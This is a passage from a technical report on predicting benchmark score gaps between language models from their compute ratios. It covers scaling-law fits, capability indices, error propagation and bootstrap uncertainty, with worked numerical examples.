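Q is accuracy after correction for guessing, and each benchmark has its own A and α. The curve has the same shape as the earlier formula for answers of several tokens, but α comes from scores instead of losses. The formula has no floor, because it assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer everything correctly. A variant caps accuracy below 100% to allow for mistakes in the answer key.

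For a compute ratio of k, A and C cancel out:

leader's Q = (trailing model's Q)^(k^(−α))

Suppose α is 0.2 and the trailing model scores 62.5% on a four-option test, so its Q is 0.5. A threefold compute lead raises Q to 0.57 and the score to 68%, while a tenfold lead raises them to 0.65 and 73%.

Krajewski and colleagues tested the law with 130 training runs, using models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. In the main test they used 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

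They also compared direct prediction with the two-step method, using the loss on benchmark answers as the intermediate quantity.

| Method | Average error (points) | Average relative error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law in compute | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| More flexible curve in compute | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two steps, linear from loss to score | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two steps, logistic from loss to score | 4.7 | 6.4% |

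The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the power law's average error is 1.5 points in this comparison and 2.0 in the main test. The 1.5 matches the law's average error on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison may have covered mainly those.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to compounding, since any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score. They add that the two-step curves often fit the smaller runs better but still predict worse. On average, though, the two-step curves in their results also fit the smaller runs worse, with typical errors of about 2 points compared with 1 for the direct curves. Part of the difference in prediction error may therefore come from the curves they chose.

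The comparison is also weak evidence about long extrapolations. Bhagia's two-step forecasts had similar errors, about 4 points when they used the loss on correct answers, but their 7-billion-parameter target had over 30 times the compute of the entire ladder. Krajewski and colleagues describe a longer direct forecast, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval from runs with about a thousandth of the compute, although success on individual problems did not always rise smoothly.

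Two extensions make the law more useful for comparing models. The first replaces compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This version had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. The second extension covers programming tests where a model gets several attempts at each problem. As the number of attempts grows, −ln Q falls as a power law, and it falls faster for models with more compute. The ratio of the lower-compute model's −ln Q to the higher-compute model's therefore grows with the number of attempts.

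The constants hold only for one training recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, performance on code and mathematics fell to about the level of guessing, but performance on general question answering still improved predictably with compute. They did not test mixture-of-experts models or the effects of post-training. The law is therefore more useful to a developer planning its next training run than to an outsider comparing two companies.

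### One curve for many developers

Outsiders can instead collect public scores and compute estimates for many developers' models. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the usual curve as

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a + b × log C)

where c is the chance level and σ is the logistic function. The main choice is whether a and b should differ between model families. (A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, usually with the same recipe, such as Llama 2.)

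Owen's 2024 work uses the same a and b for every family. This curve can predict scores for models from a developer nobody has studied, but it gives the same prediction for any two models with equal compute. Polo and colleagues consider this approach more general but less accurate than one that uses information about the family. Giving each family its own a and b leaves too little data for many of the fits, because many families have only three to five models.

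Polo and colleagues propose a compromise in which each model family has its own intercept but all families share the same slopes. The intercept measures how efficiently a family turns compute into skill, and a single model is enough to estimate it for a new family. They fit underlying skills, such as reasoning, to 12 benchmarks at once. They also enter parameters and tokens separately, so two models with equal compute but a different split between parameters and tokens can have different predicted scores.

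With a shared slope, the gap between two rivals has two parts:

logit gap = b × log k + (leader's a − trailing developer's a)

The compute ratio determines only the first part. Outsiders have to estimate the second from models the two developers have already released.

### Capability dimensions

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, derives the intermediate quantity from benchmark scores instead of loss. The researchers collected eight benchmark scores for each of 77 base models in 21 families, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised reasoning and a third that emphasised programming brought the total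 to about 97%.

Within each family, the first combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the line differed between families. This trend can't continue forever, since a weighted sum of percentages has a maximum and the logarithm of compute does not.

To predict a new benchmark, Ruan and colleagues combine the three measures into one number, P, and fit a logistic curve from P to the score. They also translate P into the compute that a reference family would need to match the model. If the reference family follows P = w × ln C + b, then

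ln(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

The reference family is Llama 2. The result is a form of effective compute that doesn't require knowing how much compute the developer used. It depends on the reference family and the benchmark, so a model's effective compute could be twice its actual compute on a programming test but less than its actual compute on a knowledge test.

For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger models. On four tasks where earlier work had reported sudden jumps in ability, the capability measures predicted scores much better than raw compute did. The forecasts they published in May 2024 also did well when they tested them on 20 models released later, including Llama 3.1 405B.

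These results are strong, but they show only that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others. To predict the larger model's score on a new test, the analyst first needs its scores on standard benchmarks. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, the forecast also relies on the line relating compute to capability in its model family, which the tests on existing models didn't need.

### The score attainable with a given amount of compute

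The methods described so far estimate typical scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fit a logistic curve in log compute and penalize predictions that are too low about 49 times as heavily as those that are too high, so the curve lies near the top of the data. They chose this threshold rather than the single best score because outliers are common.

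This line shows how well a model can do with a given amount of compute and very good post-training. The difference between its heights at C and kC estimates one developer's lead over another when both are near the best current practice. If only the developer with less compute is near it, the actual gap will be smaller and may reverse.

Compute ranks models more consistently on this measure than on base models' scores, where a model with more compute often does worse than one with less. Post-training matters more for some tests than for others. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the hardest MATH problems and on following instructions. Compute ratios are therefore more informative about knowledge tests than about tests that post-training can improve a lot.

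Zhang and colleagues tested the line by fitting it to models from one period and checking it on models from the next. If the line is right, 2% of the new models should score above it. The actual share differed from 2% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. That error is noticeable against a 2% target, since it could mean that about twice as many models as intended scored above the line.

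They also evaluated 2,400 open models that were missing from the original leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old line still marked the top of the range on most tests. The main exception was again MATH, where the attainable score rose mostly for models with a lot of compute. A line fitted to older models would therefore understate the current lead of high-compute models on MATH. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score over the whole period rose from 3% to 94% on MATH but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

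### One scale for models and benchmarks

A capability index combines scores on many benchmarks, even if no two models have taken exactly the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The approach resembles item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use compute or release dates, so the index is an independent measure for studying either.

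To relate the index to compute, they fitted a line within each of three Llama families:

capability = κ × ln C + constant

A compute ratio of k adds κ × ln k to the index, where κ is the coefficient they call k.

| Family | κ | Gain from 3× compute | Gain from 10× compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
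| Average | 0.168 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

For comparison, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 a year, so a threefold compute lead was equivalent to about four months of progress and a tenfold lead to about eight. The top ten models in the study were within about 0.2 of each other, roughly the gain from a threefold lead. But each κ comes from only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 value was so low.

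They also relate capability to METR's time horizon, which increases by a factor of e^3.69 per unit of capability. A tenfold compute lead multiplies the horizon by 4.2 with the average κ and by 2.8 with the Llama 3.1 value. The power law of Whitfill and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 as one of their two model families, also gives 2.8. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the conversion, but it doesn't show which κ applies to newer models.

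Epoch AI maintains an updated version of Ho's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on Ho's scale, depending on the version of Claude, so a tenfold compute lead corresponds to about 10 ECI points and a threefold lead to about 5. With the lowest and highest κ, the tenfold figure could be from 7 to 14. The conversion is rough, because Epoch AI has changed its fitting method and regularly updates the data.

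Turning an index gap into a score gap requires the slope of the chosen benchmark:

logit gap = benchmark slope × index gap

Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope per ECI point | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
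| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gap for a 5-point lead, 145 to 150 | 10 points | 24 points |
| Gap for a 10-point lead, 140 to 150 | 20 points | 47 points |

The same index gap produces a score gap more than twice as large on ARC-AGI, although the two benchmarks are equally difficult. Like a gap in logits, an index gap doesn't shrink just because both models approach the top of one test. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the ECI has no maximum.

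Epoch AI also reports 90% intervals for the index. In its table of frontier models, OpenAI's o1 has an ECI of 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) and the later o3 has 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The 4.4-point difference is about what a threefold lead would produce, and the intervals don't overlap. The interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6, overlaps both, so a somewhat smaller lead could easily be uncertain.

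A single scale works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean that two benchmarks rank models identically). Zhang and colleagues also found that only the first of the three main components in their data clearly rose with compute. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. When models specialise differently, the one with the lower index can score higher on the benchmark a particular user cares about.

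### Why slopes differ within a family and across developers

An analyst who plots scores against compute for many developers' models will usually get a different slope from one who studies a single family. Suppose a model's logit equals a constant plus s × log₁₀ C plus e, where e is the advantage from everything other than compute. A line fitted without e has the slope

fitted slope = s + Cov(log₁₀ C, e) / Var(log₁₀ C)

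If models with more compute also tend to have better methods, the covariance is positive and the line is too steep. This is likely in data covering several years, because newer models generally have both. On MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements in methods shared across the field multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. With their slope of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, this adds about 0.7 logits. A newer model with ten times the compute of an older one would therefore be about 1.5 logits ahead, and the slope of a line through the two would be nearly twice the actual effect of compute.

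The line can also be too flat. If developers make their small models unusually efficient, for instance by distilling larger ones, the covariance is negative. Errors in estimated compute also flatten the slope.

Fitting the slope to a single model family avoids most differences in methods, but the slope then depends on how the developer varied compute. For example, Meta trained the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on nearly the same number of tokens, so the larger one is much less overtrained. A slope fitted to such a family would overstate the score gap between two equally overtrained models.

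Mertens and colleagues combine the two approaches by using many developers' models and adjusting for developer and release period. Their estimates also show how much of a gap can come from methods. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. DeepSeek's figure is probably too low because Mertens and colleagues appear to have overcounted the compute for V3. Even after adjusting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That difference corresponds to about 1.3 logits, which is more than a tenfold compute lead would give. Some of the spread must come from specialised models and errors in the compute estimates, but it is far too large to ignore when comparing two individual models.

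### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it holds constant | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law for accuracy | Several runs with known compute | The whole recipe, including tokens per parameter in the simplest version | One developer forecasting its next run |
| One curve for all families | Scores and compute for many models | Nothing besides compute | A rough estimate for an unfamiliar developer |
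| Capability dimensions | Scores on several benchmarks, and compute for a reference family | The recipe within each family | Predicting a new benchmark for an existing model |
| Attainable score | Scores and compute for thousands of models | A high standard of post-training | Two developers near the best current practice |
| Capability index | Overlapping benchmark scores, and a slope from compute to the index | The mix of benchmarks | Comparing rivals across many tests |

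When both rivals have released their models, the analyst can read the gap from the index without the compute ratio. The analyst needs the ratio when at least one of the models doesn't exist yet, or to estimate how much of the gap compute caused.

For two future models, it is safest to start with a slope estimated with developer and period held fixed, then correct separately for efficiency using each developer's latest models. Suppose the leader will have ten times the compute, but the trailing developer's last model performed as well as a leader's model that used twice as much compute. If that advantage persists, the effective compute ratio is five. With Mertens's slope on MMLU-Pro, if the trailing model scores 50% after correction for guessing, the leader would score 63%, compared with 69% if their methods were equally efficient.

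## Adding up the uncertainty

A forecast such as "69% against 63%" needs a range, because every step from compute to score adds error. Some errors affect both models equally and drop out of the difference, while others remain. In the order an analyst meets them, the sources of error are:

1. The compute ratio, which for closed models could easily be off by a factor of two.
2. The exponent and floor of the loss curve, which come from a fit to much smaller runs.
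3. Each model's distance from the optimal curve, because of overtraining, better or worse data, or different methods.
4. The loss-to-score curve, whose midpoint, steepness and limits are also estimates.
5. Scatter around that curve, since models with the same loss can get different scores.
6. Sampling noise, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions.

### The variance of a score and of a gap

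The standard way to combine small, independent errors is to multiply each input's standard deviation by how strongly the result depends on that input, then square the products and add them. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses this rule for exponents that describe how loss falls with more data. It gets 0.185 ± 0.013 for a collection of children's stories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for Wikipedia text. Over a thousandfold increase in data, an error of 0.025 in the exponent changes the predicted reducible loss by 19%.

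For one model's loss and score, the rule gives

Var(L) ≈ (γR)² × (Var(ln C) + Var(ln e)) + Var(fit)

Var(S) ≈ m² × Var(L) + Var(curve) + τ² + S(1 − S)/n

R is the model's reducible loss, γ is the compute exponent, and e is the model's efficiency relative to the optimal curve. Var(fit) is the variance due to uncertainty in the exponent and floor. In the second line, m is the slope of the loss-to-score curve, Var(curve) is the variance due to uncertainty in that curve's constants, τ is the scatter around it, and n is the number of questions. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, γR is 0.017 nats at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a factor-of-two error in the compute estimate changes the predicted loss by about 0.012 nats.

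For the gap between a leader A and a trailing model B, the errors they share have to come out:

Var(S_A − S_B) = Var(S_A) + Var(S_B) − 2 × Cov(S_A, S_B)

If each predicted score has a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors are unrelated, the gap has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is only 1.3. When the two models are close together on the curve, the same variance can be written as

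Var(gap) ≈ m² × Var(ΔL) + ΔL² × Var(m) + Var(scatter difference) + Var(sampling difference)

An error in a shared floor cancels out of ΔL if both losses are measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. Errors in the loss-to-score curve also partly cancel if the same curve applies to both models. That is why Bhagia's ARC-Challenge forecasts were far more accurate for the difference between two models from one family than for either model's score.

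Errors from separate training data don't cancel, since each developer's models may follow their own loss-to-score curve. Errors in estimating the two developers' efficiency don't cancel either, because overestimating one developer's methods doesn't make overestimating the other's more likely.

Sampling noise partly cancels if both models answer the same questions. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, the leading model alone is right on 17% and the trailing model alone on 6%. The 11-point gap then has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the models had answered different questions of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points.

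### Delphi's loss forecast

Delphi, a suite of 88 training runs from the open project Marin, provides a good public test of the loss step. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes 81 small runs across seven compute budgets and seven larger runs for checking the extrapolation. Marin registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual value. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 628 billion tokens and used 10²³ FLOP, about 300 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs.

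Liang forecasts a loss of 2.252 for another Marin run with the same compute, so the 0.2% forecast error is about 0.0045 nats. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a tenfold compute lead lowers loss by 0.072 nats relative to a 10²³ FLOP model and by 0.032 nats relative to a 10²⁵ FLOP model. The forecast error is 6% of the larger gap and 14% of the smaller one, so a forecast this accurate can detect a tenfold lead.

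*Meta Models* (2026) reports a larger error for the Delphi team's forecasts, averaging 0.0182 nats over seven held-out runs. This is more than half the tenfold gap at 10²⁵ FLOP. The two figures may both be right, since the smaller one comes from a single run and the larger one is an average over three runs at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. They may also measure loss on different text.

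The forecast error depended heavily on the method. *Meta Models* fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to the 81 small runs and found an average error of 0.149 nats, about eight times that of the team's own forecast. The best method corrected the formula's predictions with TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from small tables of data, and reduced the average error to 0.0093 nats. But at 10²³ FLOP the corrected forecast was still off by 0.032 nats, as much as the whole loss gap from a tenfold difference in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP.

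Delphi is also an easier case than a comparison between rivals. Its runs all share the same architecture, training procedure and mixture of text, so differences in efficiency hardly matter. And a forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP would have to extrapolate another hundredfold.

### How small errors grow with distance

Lourie and colleagues derive how an error in one measured loss affects the forecast. If the floor is known, fitting a power law amounts to drawing a straight line through the logarithms of reducible loss and compute. The forecast is then a weighted sum of the measurements. For K measurements at log computes u₁ to u_K, the weight on measurement j is

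h_j = 1/K + (u\* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_i − ū)²

where u\* is the log compute of the target run and ū is the average of the measured ones. An error of ε in the log loss at scale j changes the forecast log loss by h_j × ε.

Lourie and colleagues calculate how much an error at each scale affects the prediction, using four equally spaced scales and a target one step beyond the largest. From the smallest scale to the largest, the weights are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so an error at the largest scale carries over in full and an error at the second smallest has no effect.

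The weights grow in magnitude as the target gets farther from the measurements. With measurements at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP and a target of 10²⁵, they are −1.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.9. If the four measurements have independent errors of equal size, the forecast's error is 2.5 times the error in a single measurement, compared with 1.2 times for a target of 10²².

Because the smallest scale has a negative weight, poor tuning there makes the forecasts too low. Suppose the models at 10¹⁸ FLOP are badly tuned and their reducible loss is 5% too high. The fitted line is then too steep, and the predicted reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP is 7% too low, an error of 0.007 nats. The prediction for 10²⁶ FLOP is 8.5% too low, or 0.005 nats. Since both predictions are too low, the predicted gap between them changes by only about 0.001 nats.

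In practice the floor isn't known, which is a more serious problem. Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss formula to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged for larger models, and the estimated floors varied widely. Far beyond the fitted sizes, a comparison of two methods' curves depends mostly on their estimated floors, which are unreliable.

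This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network on a stable scale. Post-normalization was projected to overtake pre-normalization at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own floor, but to stay behind if both shared one. An analyst comparing two developers' methods must also choose between separate and shared floors, and should report the result under both assumptions.

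The forecasts also depend on the range of compute the small runs cover. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits curves to the loss of further-trained models on mathematical text, and lets readers remove the largest budgets from the fit. As the fitted range shrinks, the forecasts for 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP get worse, and eventually the fit collapses.

### A tenfold advantage worked by hand

If a trailing model is trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and the leader with ten times as much, the loss gap is 0.032 nats with the refitted Chinchilla constants and 0.046 with Hoffmann's original ones.

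For the second step, take an illustrative loss-to-score curve that runs from 25% to 95% with a steepness of 20 per nat:

score = 0.25 + 0.70 / (1 + e^(20(L − L₀)))

The numbers are invented, but the steepness is realistic. A gap of 0.032 nats adds 0.64 to the logit, close to the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro for a tenfold increase in compute.

At the midpoint, where the score is 60%, the slope is 0.70 × 20 × 0.25 = 3.5 per nat, or 3.5 points for every 0.01 nats. Multiplying this slope by the loss gaps gives benchmark gaps of about 11 points with the refit and 16 with Hoffmann's constants. Delphi's error of 0.0045 nats would change the score by 1.6 points at this slope.

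These are the largest gaps this curve can produce. The table shows the gaps if the pair is actually centred elsewhere. The threefold column uses the refit's gap of 0.017 nats.

| Distance from midpoint (nats) | Slope relative to midpoint | 3× lead, refit (points) | 10× lead, refit (points) | 10× lead, Hoffmann's constants (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 5.9 | 11.1 | 15.8 |
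| 0.05 | 79% | 4.7 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| 0.10 | 42% | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.20 | 7% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A position error of 0.1 nats cuts the slope by more than half, and an outsider could realistically make an error of that size. The two Chinchilla fits give losses for the trailing model that differ by 0.06 nats, and the ordinary Chinchilla fit was off by 0.149 nats on Delphi.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found the same weakness when it repeated a two-step forecast on Delphi's models. The S-shaped curve fitted well, but the loss forecast became inaccurate once the fit excluded enough of the larger models. Even small errors in that forecast changed the predicted accuracy a lot.

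The first-order formula misses this problem at the midpoint because it estimates Var(m) from how quickly the slope changes with position, and that rate is zero there. An analyst who relied on the formula would leave out what may be the largest error.

The next table gives the other errors for a pair centred on the midpoint. The assumed errors are judgements, each roughly one standard deviation, and readers with better information can replace them.

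| Source | Assumed error | Effect on 10× gap (points) | Effect on 3× gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute ratio | Factor of 2 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Exponent and floor, varied together | 0.03 nats in the floor | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance from the optimal curve | Factor of 1.5 in each model's efficiency | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Steepness of the loss-to-score curve | 20% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Scatter around the curve | 2 points for each model | 2.8 | 2.8 |
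| Benchmark sampling | 1,000 different questions for each model | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Combined | Square root of the summed squares | 5.9 | 6.0 |

A tenfold compute lead gives a gap of 11.1 ± 5.9 points, and a threefold lead gives 5.9 ± 6.0. The errors are about the same size, although the first gap is almost twice the second. If the errors are normally distributed, the model with more compute has about a 3% chance of scoring lower with a tenfold lead and a 16% chance with a threefold lead.

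For the tenfold lead, position on the curve is the largest source of error. An error of 0.1 nats reduces the gap by 6.4 points, more than twice the effect of any row in the table. For the threefold lead, the same error reduces the gap by 3.4 points, about as much as a factor-of-two error in the compute ratio.

If the trailing model exists, an analyst can remove most of the position error by using its actual score. A score of 54% places the model just below the midpoint of the illustrative curve, whatever its loss. Efficiency, scatter and the compute ratio then contribute about equally to the error in the tenfold gap.

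The efficiency error could also be much larger than the table assumes. If log efficiency is normally distributed, the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found implies a standard deviation of about a factor of four for each model, which would raise the efficiency error to about 10 points for a tenfold lead. That is too pessimistic for two well-known general models, but efficiency could easily be the largest source of uncertainty for an unfamiliar developer.

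### Bootstrap and simulation

Simulation handles curved relationships and shared errors better than the first-order formula. It works as follows:

1. Draw a new set of small training runs from the original set, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Refit the loss curve to this set. This is called a bootstrap.
2. Draw a compute ratio and an efficiency for each model from their plausible ranges.
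3. Calculate both models' losses with the same refitted constants, then convert them to scores with a loss-to-score curve refitted in the same way. Use separate curves if the models had different training data.
4. Add random scatter and sampling noise to each score, and record the gap.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the middle 90% of the recorded gaps.

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) did the first step 1,500 times for its own scaling law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) used a variant called the wild bootstrap, which keeps every run but randomly changes each run's distance from the fitted curve. The paper refitted the floor, scale and exponent together each time.

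Simulation changes the central estimate as well as the range. If the pair's position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats around the midpoint, the average tenfold gap is 6.8 points instead of 11.1, and the average threefold gap is 3.6 instead of 5.9. The averages are lower because the predicted gap is largest at the midpoint, so any error in position makes it smaller.

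The floor, scale and exponent have to come from the same refit, because they compensate for one another. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, so the exponent has to be larger to match the slope of the data. The table shows the effect of moving the refitted Chinchilla floor by its standard error of 0.03 nats. In the third column, the exponent and scale also change so that the curve keeps the same height and slope at 10²¹ FLOP. In the last column, only the exponent changes.

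| Change in floor (nats) | Matching exponent | 10× gap, all constants adjusted | 10× gap, only the exponent changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.03 | 0.168 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| +0.03 | 0.190 | 0.028 | 0.017 |

Changing the exponent alone makes the range about five times too wide, because the curve no longer passes through the data. Changing the floor alone doesn't change the gap, because it shifts both losses equally. Drawing the constants independently therefore exaggerates the uncertainty from the exponent and ignores the uncertainty from the floor.

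A bootstrap can also miss combinations of constants that fit almost equally well. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) started all 500 of its refits from the original solution, and notes that this explores only the area around it. When it ran 400 fits from new starting points, it found a wide range of constants that fit almost equally well. Some refits should therefore start from different points.

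Measured losses provide a separate check on the floor, which can't be higher than the lowest loss any model has achieved on the same text under the same conditions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) repeated its analysis with two floors, an extrapolated value of 0.593 bits per byte and the lowest measured loss, 0.638, from the open model Kimi-K2-Base. At four bytes per token, the two floors differ by about 0.12 nats. Moving the refitted Chinchilla floor over a range that wide, 0.06 nats either way, gives tenfold gaps from 0.025 to 0.039 nats if the other constants adjust.

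### Errors that a fit's interval leaves out

A bootstrap assumes that the formula has the right shape. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, illustrate this with synthetic runs, where the 90% band widens as the forecast moves away from the data. They note that the band is conditional on the power law and an assumed floor. If the real curve bends, or if the training method changes at larger scales, the true loss can fall well outside the band.

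For a tenfold difference in compute, Kaplan's formula gives a loss gap five times the refit's, which shows how large this error can be. Resampling the runs would not reveal it, because Kaplan's formula has no floor however many times it is fitted. The second step, from loss to benchmark score, has the same problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* criticises logistic loss-to-score curves for high bias, meaning errors that come from the curve's rigid shape and don't disappear with more data.

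The practical remedy is to repeat the simulation with several plausible formulas and report each result separately. The formulas should at least include a loss curve whose exponent can vary with model size and a loss-to-score curve with a different upper limit. Predicting held-out larger runs well is a reason to prefer a formula, but fitting the small runs closely is not enough.

Reports should also state which errors an interval covers, as *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) does. Its intervals come from resampling the held-out results 10,000 times while keeping the fitted laws fixed. The paper states that the intervals leave out uncertainty from random training differences and from fitting the laws, so readers can see that they are too narrow to serve as full forecast ranges.

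### A template for reporting a gap

The right-hand column fills in the template for the tenfold example, with the trailing model's score known.

| What to report | Worked example |
| --- | --- |
| Compute ratio and its range | 10× in pretraining compute; one standard deviation covers 5× to 20× |
| Trailing model | 10²⁵ FLOP, observed score of 54% |
| Efficiency | Same expected efficiency, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5 |
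| Loss curve | Chinchilla formula with refitted constants |
| Loss gap | 0.032 nats; 0.028 to 0.035 from the constants alone |
| Loss-to-score curve | Illustrative logistic curve, 25% to 95%, 20 per nat, shared by both models |
| Score gap | 11 points, with a 90% range of 1 to 21 |
| Largest sources of error | Efficiency, scatter and the compute ratio |
| Not included | Other curve shapes, differences in training data, post-training |

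If the leader has about ten times the pretraining compute of a model that scores 54%, and their methods are about equally efficient, the leader should score 1 to 21 points higher, with a central estimate of 11, provided that both models follow the same loss-to-score curve.

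## Where the mapping has failed

The range of 1 to 21 points in the worked example holds only if both models follow the same known curve from loss to score. On many benchmarks, researchers have found no usable curve, or have fitted one to models too weak to show where scores begin to rise. In other cases, a curve that works for one developer's models fails for another's.

### Benchmarks with no clean trend

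In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) measured how often benchmark scores follow a predictable trend. They plotted scores against loss for the 46 benchmarks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They counted a trend as predictable if it was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as Gadre's exponential. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) met this standard. The other 28 fell into five groups.

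| Group | What happens to the score as loss falls |
| --- | --- |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then climbs steeply |

This doesn't contradict Gadre's accurate forecasts of an average score, because that average covered only 17 benchmarks on which a small model already scored well above chance. The 39% may be too pessimistic. A benchmark in the breakthrough group could follow an ordinary S-curve, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat part but easy once some models have reached the slope. Some trendless benchmarks may have been too hard for Gadre's models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters.

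The choice of test text can reverse a conclusion about which training data is better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so models trained on it predict code well without being any better at answering questions.

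Details of the experiment matter too. Lourie and colleagues found ten benchmarks that both Gadre's team and a second project, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, had used. They measured loss on C4 for 200 of the second project's checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and found clear differences on three of the ten:

- CommonsenseQA had a clean trend in the second project but a nonmonotonic one in Gadre's data. Gadre's version offered fewer answer choices.
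- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared trendless in the second project because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Gadre's wider range showed a trend.
- MMLU scores improved in both projects, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly.

An analyst can catch many of these problems by plotting each benchmark separately before fitting a curve, and repeating the plot with a second test text. If the second text changes which developer's models look better at a given loss, a single curve can't convert the loss gap into a score gap. Averaging several well-behaved benchmarks reduces noise, but won't fix a benchmark on which better models score lower.

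The data came from only two projects, which may share biases, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques might make the trends more reliable. Their later *Small-Scale Experiments* attributes the unreliable trends partly to poor tuning, which affects the pretraining runs first and then every later stage of training and testing.

### Small models that score near zero

A curve fitted to scores near zero can give almost any forecast. Suppose two models score 0.5% and 1% on a 256-question test, and the second has ten times the compute of the first. A logistic curve through those scores predicts 4% for a model with a hundred times the compute of the second. If the second model had answered about three more questions correctly and scored 2%, the forecast would be 25%.

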